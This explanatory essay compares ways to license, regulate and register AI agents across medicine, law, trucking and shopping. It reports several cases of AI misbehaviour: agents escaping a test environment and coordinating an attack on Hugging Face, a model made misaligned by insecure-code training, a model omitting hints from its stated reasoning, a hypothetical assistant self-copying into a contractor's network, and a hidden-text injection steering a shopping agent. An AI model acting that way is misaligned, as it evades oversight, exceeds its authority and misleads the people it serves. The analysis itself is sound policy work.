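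Every new company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years. During that time, the August text, version 2.0, would let the state's licensing director restrict the company to certain areas, conditions or numbers of patients, and require physicians to review a set number of cases. To get a full licence, the company would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty. The limits on place and patient numbers would not apply to consenting patients with severe or multiple chronic conditions if a physician supported their access, so some of the sickest patients could use a service that the state had not yet cleared for wider use.

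The director would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide it, or 120 if the company's plans for collecting data needed a full ethics review. If she missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence once its representative swore that it met the requirements for safety, insurance and reporting. In the August text, that licence would last for 90 days or until the director decided, whichever came first. Although the licence would be temporary, patients would rely during that time on the company's own statement that it met the requirements.

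Restricting AI providers as a group would be harder than disciplining a single company, which the director could do without the advisory board's approval. Any rule that materially narrowed what providers may do would need the support of two-thirds of the board, whose members the governor would choose. The August text gives the board nine members: four clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as technology, ethics and administration. A rule would need six votes, so the clinicians and the public member together would be one short. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

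Each company that runs supervised or autonomous AI would name a physician as medical director to oversee its safety procedures and the range of its work. The post alone would not make the director professionally liable for the AI's outputs. Under English rules, by contrast, Garfield's named solicitors are responsible for every output.

### What the act's critics object to

Physicians and nurses object mainly to the loss of a human check. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for independent physicians in Iowa, wanted a person with health-care training to act as a safety check on such new systems, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). The head of the Montana Nurses Association predicted that hospitals would have one more reason not to hire enough staff, according to *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as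 teachers. Health workers also fear that hospitals could use the act's ban on protecting the professions' economic interests to attack minimum staffing rules.

Michael Massey, a physician in training, told the union that he saw nothing in the act that would hold anyone accountable for an AI's mistakes. Azra Bihorac makes a narrower objection in Nonalgorithmic. She accepts that the state could fine the company or take away its licence, but points out that software would make the decision and that the act would shield the only physician in the structure. She also argues that the two-thirds rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

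Some opponents dislike the act because it creates more government. In *House Bill 945*, a review for the small-government Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) scored Idaho's version minus six and objected to its new 11-member board.

The Cicero Institute replies that patients already use health apps that nobody oversees, and that a licence would bring them under regulation. It says shortages of doctors are harming patients now, especially in rural areas. On accountability, it points out that licensed companies would have to carry malpractice insurance and post a bond, so an injured patient could claim compensation. It defends the deadline as protection against officials who block an application by ignoring it, and the two-thirds rule as protection against professions that want to keep out competitors.

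The reply on compensation answers much of Massey's objection, but the defence of the two-thirds rule is weaker. Although Friedman's worry that a trade will capture its licensing board is serious, the rule would also slow a regulator that had found the same dangerous fault at several companies. The American Medical Association's liability brief of October 2026 suggests a different way to involve firms. According to Nonalgorithmic, it would hold health systems responsible for where and how they use AI, developers for what they build, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

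### When the truck has no driver

Some truck journeys in the US already require no personal licence, though the company still needs permission to operate. In 2018 the US Department of Transportation said it would no longer assume that a commercial vehicle's driver was human or on board. If software drives and the cab is empty, nobody needs a commercial driver's licence, and the limits on working hours and the medical examination have no one to apply to. The carrier's own duties still apply. No federal agency gives the software a driving test before it goes on the road, though the government can order a recall if it later finds a defect.

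Some of a driver's duties require a person. When a truck stops on a highway, its driver must set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes. In December 2024 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused to let Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, use flashing lights on the cab instead, but it granted the company a temporary waiver in October 2025.

States decide who may run driverless vehicles on their roads. A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, and deemed the system licensed without any test. Under a 2025 law, a company has needed the state's authorisation since 28 May 2026 to run vehicles commercially with no human driver. The company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the system fails, and it must give the emergency services a plan for dealing with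 the vehicles. The state can suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

California issues permits for self-driving vehicles to manufacturers, which include companies that fit driving systems to other firms' vehicles. Since 1 July 2026, police in the state have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The rules had long excluded heavy trucks, but in April 2025 the state proposed allowing them.

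Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which built the trucks and was a supplier Aurora could not easily do without. Aurora maintained that its system did not need the observer, and no permit required one.

### Britain's two companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the duties between two roles. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers for how the vehicle drives. It will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must show that it is reputable, financially sound and able to do the job. If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company can fill both roles.

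The regulator would look first to the self-driving entity if a delivery van with nobody aboard hit a cyclist because its software misread the road, and to the operator if the van broke down on a level crossing and nobody in the control room answered its alert.

Some vehicles will still carry a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. This person cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but must respond when it signals them to take control. This would spare users much of the blame that Rafaela Vasquez faced in Arizona, although Vasquez was testing an unfinished system and the immunity covers only authorised ones.

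The Act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes it a crime for either company to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide false or misleading safety information, and managers can go to prison for it. A rule like that might have deterred Boeing's staff from misleading the FAA. Most of the scheme still needs detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to allow small passenger trials from spring 2026 and have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

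In medicine, the developer would take the place of the self-driving entity, and the clinic would take the place of the operator. Their responsibilities would be harder to separate than in driving, because a car's cameras are fitted at the factory, whereas each clinic decides which records its agent can see. In the lisinopril case, the developer could blame the clinic for the missing letters, and the clinic could blame the developer for designing an agent that renews drugs without them. A medical version of the Act would have to settle in advance who is responsible, for example by requiring the developer to list the records its agent needs.

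### Providers and deployers in Europe

The EU's AI Act draws a similar line across many industries, but a deployer does not need a licence. For high-risk systems, the main duties are:

| Subject | Provider (usually the developer) | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety before use | Assess the risks, test the system and document that it complies | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Data | Check the data used to train and test the system | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
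| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand and stop it | Assign competent people with the authority to do so |
| Problems in service | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor use, keep logs for at least six months, stop using a system that appears dangerous and tell the provider |

The duty on input data fits the lisinopril case well. A renewal agent would probably count as high-risk in Europe, as a medical device that needs outside certification. The clinic controlled which records the agent received, and a medication list without the specialist's letters was arguably not good enough for renewing prescriptions.

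A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. A clinic that set up a general-purpose assistant to renew prescriptions could therefore take on all the duties in the middle column, most of which it could not carry out.

These duties are not yet in force. For listed uses such as recruitment, they start on 2 December 2027, the same deferred date as the oversight duty. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, the 2026 amendments moved them to 2 August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to companies that build on their models. Garfield would fall outside the high-risk rules even after 2027, because the Act's list covers AI that helps courts interpret the law but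 not AI that helps a law firm prepare a claim.

### What a firm's licence can miss

A well-run firm can still use a bad agent. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. These reports don't show how common AI-related mistakes are, since many probably go unnoticed. *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’* (Cox, 2026) notes that such mistakes have also embarrassed large, well-resourced firms, including Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell. A firm's size and reputation evidently do not guarantee that it will check what its software writes.

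The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI*, issued on 17 August 2026, reminded solicitors that they remain accountable for work done with AI. Firms must also have effective systems for supervising that work. These duties give the SRA somebody to discipline after a mistake, but they don't establish beforehand whether a particular tool is accurate. The SRA's announcement about Garfield likewise described checks on the firm's processes but gave no maximum error rate for the system.

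A regulator that licenses firms could ask them for test results on their AI systems. Conclusive Legal, an AI-driven litigation firm that opened on 24 November 2026 with SRA approval, has a solicitor check everything before it leaves the firm. Its founder said that its system had found 151 of the 152 issues planted in a document, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). The result is promising, but it comes from the firm's own test. The evidence would be stronger if the SRA had chosen the test documents. The firm should also have to repeat the test whenever the model changes, because otherwise its licence may end up covering a worse model than the one tested.

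Some companies can avoid the licence. In late 2026 the British government named four companies as examples of AI that widens access to justice, and three of them were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). One of the three, Contend, explains people's legal rights and helps them prepare documents. It needs no SRA authorisation because English law reserves so little legal work. Its customers therefore lack the protections that Garfield's customers have, including compulsory insurance, though the two services may look much alike to a layperson.

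A firm can also disappear. The law firm PM Law closed without warning on 2 February 2026, and the SRA (2026) had to step in to protect its clients. US trucking has a worse problem with "chameleon carriers", which build up a bad safety record, close, and register again under a new name. In 2012 Congress's audit office reported that 18 per cent of new carriers with signs of being chameleons had been in severe crashes, compared with 6 per cent of other new carriers. An AI company would find it even easier to return under a new name, since it has no trucks that an inspector might recognise.

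The Cicero act has some defences against shell companies. In the August text, anyone who owns at least 10 per cent of the company must undergo a criminal background check. The company must also have a plan to transfer all patient records within 72 hours if it fails or loses its licence. A background check would not necessarily reveal that an owner's last company had lost its licence, so the state would also need to ask about that.

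The hardest problem for small firms is that they rent the model. Conclusive Legal's system runs on another company's frontier model, and most clinics would be in a similar position. The Cicero act would make licensed companies keep a copy of every version of their system for two years, so that the state could replay a decision. But it exempts components that the company cannot access, such as general-purpose language models. If the model had processed the specialist's letter incorrectly, the state might be unable to replay that step.

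A small clinic also cannot learn much from its own results. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 5,000 renewals. A clinic that handles 10,000 a year would see about two, which may look unrelated. A developer with a thousand such customers would have about 2,000 to study, if the clinics reported them. Before signing a contract, a large hospital chain could insist on seeing those reports and being told of every update. A clinic with three physicians will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, so a regulator that wanted the clinic to have the same information would have to require the developer to provide it.

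## The case for licensing the AI agent itself

Supporters of licensing the agent point out that it does the work. In the lisinopril case, the agent read the medication list and renewed the drug, while the only licence belonged to a physician who never looked at that renewal. A regulator could also test the agent directly. A clinic that sees two serious errors a year cannot tell whether its agent is good enough, and a supervising physician sees even fewer.

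The case for licensing the agent is stronger because it can be copied. Examiners have to test physicians one at a time, because one physician's result is no evidence about the next. But a thousand clinics can run copies of the same agent, so one test could cover them all. Suppose a thorough supervised trial cost $500,000 and the agent then handled 10 million prescription renewals. The trial would cost 5 cents per renewal, compared with $12.50 for a physician's five-minute review. The drawback is that if the agent were wrong about a drug, it would endanger patients at every clinic that used it, rather than only one physician's patients.

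A licence with a defined scope would also let a regulator expand an agent's authority gradually. The regulator could first let the agent renew prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs with a physician's sign-off, drop the sign-off after a year of good results, and add diabetes drugs later. Medical residents earn independence task by task in much the same way.

Alon Bergman told Penn LDI that AI that helps doctors work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because their number still limits how many patients they can see. Only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision would add capacity. If he is right, requiring a doctor to approve every decision would leave many rural patients waiting weeks for an appointment or driving hours to get to one.

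### Board exams and a residency for software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most clinical AI as medical devices, and manufacturers submit each device for a stated use. By late 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, according to Bressman and colleagues. They argue that generative models strain this system because the same model can do many kinds of work. A model that summarises a patient's notes can also suggest a diagnosis if someone asks.

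*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) describes another weakness. Regulators learn about faulty devices largely from reports made after the devices are in use, and the FDA has estimated that it hears of only 0.5 per cent of incidents. When a product is autonomous, its user may be a patient, who is less able than a physician to recognise a bad result.

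Morrell and colleagues therefore proposed that the FDA treat such products somewhat like nurse practitioners. The agency would decide whether each product could work independently, in collaboration with a physician or under a physician's direct supervision. Products that needed a physician would have a written protocol listing which functions were switched on, and a regulator could revoke the protocol after complaints. The clinic in the lisinopril case could have used such a protocol to switch off renewals for anyone recently in hospital.

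The 2025 proposal, which Carmel Shachar co-wrote with Bressman, follows the stages of a physician's career more closely. The agent would first take AI board examinations, technical tests of each competence it needs. It would then enter a supervised pilot at a nationally accredited "implementation center", a health system with expertise in AI. Penn LDI calls this stage an AI "residency". The resulting licence would specify the agent's functions, the patients it could serve, its degree of autonomy and how a clinician should supervise each function.

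A licensed agent would still need local privileges, as a surgeon does. A committee at each health system would check how the agent worked there and decide which of the licensed functions to allow. If local results fell short, the committee could withdraw a privilege or switch the model off. Every year the agent would retake updated tests, and the licensing board would review its clinical results. The board would also handle complaints and keep a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them.

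Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal digital licensing board, but they would give existing bodies part of the work. The FDA could keep assessing products before they go on sale, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states. State medical boards could take on continuing oversight and discipline, with a federal body to keep their standards consistent.

As the agent gained autonomy, liability would move from the clinician and the institution to the developer, so a developer would have a reason not to seek autonomy for an agent it didn't trust. But the developer might prefer to keep a restricted licence indefinitely, sell the agent to clinics too busy to supervise it properly, and leave them with the liability. To prevent that, the board would have to check how clinics used the agent.

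The agent in the lisinopril case might well have passed its residency, because a large health system with AI expertise would probably have given it hospital letters in a form it could read. The fault would have appeared only at the small clinic, where letters arrived as scanned images and someone had to notice. Local privileges are meant to catch such problems, but a practice with a few physicians is unlikely to have an AI committee.

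### One clinic at a time

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* on 29 April 2026 that the agent be tested where it would work. Bergman's example to Penn LDI was a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. The agent would first have to match the human median on the physicians' licensing exams and take any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat patients at the centre under clinicians' review.

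An AI agent that did well enough would receive a licence for one or two years. Bergman suggests that it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. It would pass anything serious or outside its scope to a human. An agent with that licence could not have renewed the lisinopril prescription by itself.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developers' fees. The office would certify agents against a performance standard. States would have to accept its certification, but they could still regulate matters such as supervision and scope of practice.

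| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Generative AI in clinical work, including supervised tools | Agents that plan and act without human supervision |
| Examination | New tests for each competence | Physicians' own exams, with the human median as the pass mark |
| Supervised period | At accredited centres | At the clinic where the agent will work |
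| What the licence covers | Functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with local privileges on top | One model with a defined scope in one setting |
| Renewal or re-testing | Tests every year | Renewal every one or two years |
| Regulator | A federal digital board, with roles for the FDA and state boards | One new federal office whose certification binds the states |

The most important difference is where the supervised period takes place. Bergman's version would be more likely to expose the unread letters, because reviewers would work with that clinic's own files. But it would lose part of the saving from testing an agent once for everyone. Reviewing 300 cases at five minutes each would take a physician at each clinic 25 hours and cost about $3,750. Most clinics could probably afford that, but a health centre with no physicians would have to find reviewers elsewhere and give them access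 to its complete records.

Neither plan relies on exams alone, which is sensible because a good score may be weak evidence of how an agent handles untidy records. Somebody still has to decide what counts as adequate performance in the clinic. For this, Bergman would draw on the bodies that accredit residency programmes and hospitals, and on the specialty boards that certify physicians. These bodies know a great deal about clinical competence, but they also include many physicians whose colleagues would compete with the agents, so Friedman's warning about trades that keep out competitors applies here too. Funding the office through developers' fees could create the opposite pressure, to license agents too readily.

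### Permission without a medical licence

The American Medical Association opposes licensing AI as a physician, but the governance framework it released in October 2026 has much in common with these proposals. The framework starts from the principle that an agent should take on clinical functions only if evidence supports its use and it continues to perform well (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). It then sets out four questions covering which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. At the end of the month, the AMA added more detail on how responsibility should be divided (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

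The AMA says that permission under the framework is not a licence to practise medicine, and it has some grounds for the distinction. The permission would cover only one defined clinical function, and AMA policy would keep the agent within a physician-led team. Bergman, by contrast, wants some agents to work outside such a team.

In other respects, the disagreement is partly about words, because a legislature could make the AMA's kind of authorisation compulsory and so turn it into a narrow licence. The AMA cannot grant or enforce such a licence.

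The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would come closer to giving AI a physician's legal status. It would let AI qualify under federal law as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill does not specify which drugs the AI could prescribe, in which settings, or whether a physician would have to review its decisions. The FDA and the states would therefore have to judge whether the AI was competent to prescribe.

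The bill's sponsor, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, argues that medicine must adapt to the rapid growth of medical knowledge and that technology can save time and money. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, told MedPage Today that the bill seemed premature because it covered both very low-risk and very high-risk drugs. But he thought AI prescribing could be good if developers proved it worked and regulators controlled it tightly.

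A similar bill that Schweikert introduced in January 2023 never got out of committee. The current one went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### An economic argument for licensing agents

The argument for licensing agents extends beyond medicine. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) starts from the problem that no contract can cover every situation. A clinic might ask for "routine renewals for stable patients" and leave the rest unstated. A new nurse given that instruction would probably open an unread letter from a hospital, because she would know without being told that it might matter. People rely on such shared norms to fill the gaps in their contracts.

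Developers face the same problem when they specify what an AI agent should do, and they cannot be sure what goals the agent has learned. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws. After the training, the model also advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin, which it had not done before. A customer who tested only the model's code would have missed that change.

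Hadfield and Koh conclude that markets may need "a digital analog of occupational licensing" to work efficiently. Agents might need specialised training before they could work in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. This requirement governs how developers build an agent, so it is more like the standard for aircraft software than a bar exam. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether governments or private bodies should do the licensing.

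Lawsuits might not be an adequate substitute for licensing. As Hadfield and Koh point out, the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and users increasingly give agents very general instructions. A developer could argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent did for a particular customer. A licensing body would not have to prove who was at fault before refusing to let an untested agent work.

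Economic theory supports part of this argument. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can make a market work better when buyers can't judge quality. Without one, good sellers may leave because they can't charge more than bad ones. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

The argument is therefore stronger for customers such as patients and small clinics, who can do little to test an agent before using it, than for a large bank, which can run its own tests, refuse to buy, and negotiate compensation if the agent fails. Neither work measures how much harm unlicensed agents cause or how much a licence would reduce it, so the theory does not establish that the benefits of licensing would exceed the costs.

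### Approving a model and licensing a role

Licensing an agent for a job is different from approving a general model before its developer releases it. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require such approval for advanced models, but it had not become law by early December 2026. According to Penn LDI, a 2026 White House executive order suggests voluntary federal review of some of the most powerful models before release if they affect national security.

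This kind of review mainly concerns dangers a model could pose wherever people use it, such as helping someone attack computer networks. A role licence concerns whether one configured system does a particular job well enough. A model that poses none of these dangers could still renew the wrong drugs. Bergman makes this point about the executive order, arguing that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

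The FAA makes a similar distinction in aviation, issuing type certificates for engines as well as for whole aircraft. An approved engine can still end up in an unsafe aircraft, so the aircraft's manufacturer must show that the engine works properly with the rest of the aircraft. Similarly, a company could use the same approved model to build one agent that renews prescriptions and another that drafts legal claims. Each agent would need its own role licence, because testing one would reveal little about the other.

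Approving the model could still help with role licensing. If examiners found that a model often misread dates, for example, they could warn the regulators of every agent built on it. But withdrawing approval might not stop people from using the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical settings that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running and modifying the model. Even then, a medical regulator could forbid clinics from using it for prescriptions.

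### What suspension means for software

Suspending an agent's licence would protect patients by stopping the agent. The developer would also lose revenue, giving the people who can improve the agent a reason to do so. Critics object that the threat of suspension cannot make an agent more careful, since it has no career to lose. Supporters can reply that regulators approve dangerous products without expecting the products to fear punishment.

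Medicine already has a precedent in IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. The software examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a physician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), by Abràmoff and colleagues, reports that among 819 patients the software detected 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others. The FDA limited the software's use to certain adults with diabetes and to one model of camera. The developer has said it accepts liability for the software's performance and carries malpractice insurance.

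IDx-DR is good evidence that a regulator can approve an autonomous system for a clinical task and leave responsibility with a company, but it is weaker evidence for licensing a general agent. The software has one kind of input and a few possible results, so a trial could sample its work fairly well. Regulators who license a physician also rely on her conscience when a patient has a problem no examiner anticipated. The broader an agent's work, the more regulators would have to rely on it to behave well in situations nobody tested.

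Critics also doubt that an agent can explain its decisions reliably. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints about the answers to exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a regulator could not assume this.

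People's explanations are not fully reliable either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. A medical board could check an agent's account against the patient's file, as it would a physician's.

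A regulator could also rerun an agent's case with one fact changed, which no board can do with a physician. In the lisinopril case, it could rerun the renewal with the specialist's letter supplied as readable text. If the agent then refused the drug, the fault probably lay in the clinic's failure to give it the letter. If it renewed the drug anyway, the agent had a more serious problem. These reruns could settle much of the dispute between the clinic and the developer, and they would be more informative than asking the agent for its reasons. The regulator would need the exact version of the agent and the records it had seen. It would also have to repeat each run several times, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

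The hardest objection is that an agent's conduct may depend on how a firm configures it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates the problem. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported. Bergman cites this model as a reason for every health system to test AI on its own patients.

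Both licensing plans address this objection, one through local privileges and the other by licensing the agent for a single setting. But both then depend on the deploying firm to report changes. A clinic could change the agent's instructions or cut off its access to some records the day after the agent was licensed, and the regulator would not know unless the clinic reported it. The agent cannot take on that duty, since it may be unable to tell that records are missing. Licensing the agent would therefore also require enforceable duties for the clinic.

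## The case for registering agents without judging their competence

Licensing an agent requires a test that predicts how it will behave after a clinic has configured it, and it is not clear that anyone can write one. A register needs no such test because it records only which agents are at work and who answers for each. Supporters want governments to start with a register, because a person harmed by an agent cannot complain, sue or ask for a suspension until she knows whose agent it was. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield observes that most work on AI governance concerns which rules to adopt. She argues that legal infrastructure for making and applying rules is also needed, and gives registers of autonomous agents as one example.

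The patient in the lisinopril case would have learned little from a register, since she already knew which clinic had renewed her prescription, but a register could have helped other patients. If each entry listed the product and the clinic, a regulator that learned of the unread letters could have warned every other clinic using the same agent.

Registration matters more when the parties are strangers. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

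The agents came from a well-known company, so there was somebody to hold responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November California filed a case accusing OpenAI of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. In the newsletter AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that future attacks may be harder to trace, because an attacker might cover its tracks or an agent might have nobody behind it.

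### Counting agents

Even an honest user may be unable to say which agent did what. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets her AI assistant improve her slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to inspect nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to her door because her home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, an outside mapping service says it only passed on its users' data, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

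Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each act to a person or company, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity tells the AIs apart, so that a penalty affects the one that misbehaved. They compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. But if each twin is content whenever either of them gets her way, the law has to punish both.

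Several features of AI agents make them hard to tell apart:

- An agent can split into a swarm, which might count as one agent or as many.
- Models from different companies can work together on one task.
- An owner can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory bit by bit until nothing of the original remains.
- Some agents exist for seconds and others for years.
- A copy may inherit only the model's weights, or its instructions and memory as well, and two copies may then diverge.
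- Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and its behaviour can mislead.

Registering every copy of an agent would soon fill the register with agents that no longer existed, while listing only models would group millions of unrelated users under a single entry.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would register an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, instead of counting the AIs. An A-corp is a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record. The owners would normally risk no more than the value of their stake. Courts could hold them liable for more if they had left the A-corp without enough money, used it to hide fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

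Each A-corp would have a unique number and a master key, a secret string of data used to produce digital signatures. The AI that managed the A-corp would use the key to issue its copies tokens with narrower powers. One token might let a copy read network settings but not change them, while another might let a copy spend up to $100. The register would hold the matching public key, so a bank or shop could check a signature in a fraction of a second. It would not need to know whether it had dealt with the same copy the day before.

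Any act with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not plead that a subordinate agent had exceeded its instructions. Investigators could trace the token to the master key and then to the owners, but only where somebody had required a signature. The routers in the FBI story accepted default passwords, so the agents could have connected without showing a token.

The A-corp is also supposed to solve the problem of thick identity without anyone examining the agents' goals. An AI manager could lose the A-corp's money by sharing its powers with an agent that had different goals, so it would have good reason to choose agents carefully and monitor them. An A-corp that chose badly would eventually run out of money to pay for the computing power its agents need. In effect, the market would test competence after the agents had started work. This might be tolerable for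 an agent that restocks a warehouse, but in a clinic, patients could be harmed long before the A-corp went bankrupt. The theory also hasn't been tested in practice.

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to insist on A-corp credentials voluntarily, but they think the law will eventually have to require them. Voluntary checks don't protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who never chose to deal with it. Some agents will present false credentials, and some customers, such as money launderers, will prefer not to know. A shop that never checks can also claim afterwards that it didn't know anything was wrong.

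The law would require an agent to hold a valid registration for any economically significant act and to present its credentials. The business it dealt with would have to check them, and might share liability for any harm if it did not. Presenting false credentials could bring civil or criminal penalties. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance, health care and driving. People who shopped for themselves would face no new checks.

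According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress was considering a bill from President Javier Milei in August 2026, and a similar July proposal to Delaware's legislature would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company". They doubt that agents need legal personhood to be accountable, because existing law on negligence, property and companies may be enough. An owner might also use the new entity to escape liability.

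### Identifying agents without a new legal person

Kolt discusses a simpler tool, an agent identifier, which indicates that an AI agent took part in an activity. It would work alongside logs of the agent's actions and real-time monitoring. He points out that developers can build agents to record their work in more detail than a human employee could, although the reasoning in those records may be unreliable.

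Werbach proposes three tiers of registration. The basic tier gives the agent a unique identifier. The standard tier adds a defined set of attributes and offers legal protections, such as limited liability, in return. Full registration requires someone to post a bond that can pay for harm and to adopt a dispute-settlement contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects insurers to use the information in the register, which would give firms another reason to register even without a government mandate. That could work for online shopping, where a seller can turn an unregistered agent away. It would do much less for a pedestrian, who can't ask for registration before an accident.

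Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a privacy-protecting design from an August 2026 workshop. A third-party registry links the agent to a legally responsible person or company and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In digital identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that a user has a different identifier for each business, so two shops can't match their records. Like a number plate, the identifier reveals little by itself, but someone with good reason can ask the registry to trace it.

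The registry could also hold a profile that lists the agent's underlying models, the tests it has taken, its provider and what it may do. A shop could ignore the agent's identity for a small sale, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A neutral party would hold sensitive details and release them only under due process of law if the agent had caused harm. Industry could start such a scheme with existing technical standards and no new legislation.

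If identifiers are easy to get, one operator can collect thousands of them and abandon each after a fraud. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an April draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would tie each identity to a security chip whose key nobody can copy. A thousand identities would then require a thousand devices. Agents without such hardware could join at a lower level of trust and build a reputation. An honest firm that ran 17 short-lived copies of an agent would need either 17 devices or one identity for all the copies, and sharing an identity would bring back the problem of counting agents.

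A delegation credential shows what the user asked for, which none of these identifiers does. It is a signed record of what an agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when, and the user can withdraw it. Blycha and colleagues caution that current technical systems can show that someone gave an agent access, but not whether that person had the authority to do so. For example, an office assistant might let an agent order $50,000 of equipment when her employer allows her to spend only $500.

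### One purchase by an agent

Companies are already building the technical side of registering agents for shopping. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that by January 2026 PayPal, Google and Amazon had launched protocols that let agents make purchases.

In this invented example, a man's dishwasher breaks, and he asks his agent to buy a new one. He signs a delegation credential that lets it buy one dishwasher for at most $600 by Friday. His agent asks another company's agent to compare prices and gives that agent a token that lets it read the request but not spend money. His agent picks a $540 machine and presents its own identifier and the credential to the shop.

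| Who checks | What they check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The registry, before the agent starts work | A real person or company answers for the agent | The agent shops badly |
| The shop | The signature is genuine, the registration is current and the order is for one dishwasher | The machine doesn't suit this customer |
| The payment company | The price is under $600 and the customer has not withdrawn permission | A cheaper machine would have done |
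| The customer, usually afterwards | The agent's record of what it did | Choices that the record doesn't explain |

If the agent had tried to spend $900, the payment would have failed, like a credit card charge over the limit. But if the agent bought a 24-inch-wide dishwasher for an 18-inch gap, every check would succeed and the man would have a machine he couldn't use. The checks would also succeed if a seller hid text on its web page that got the agent to add a $50 warranty, because the total would still be under the limit.

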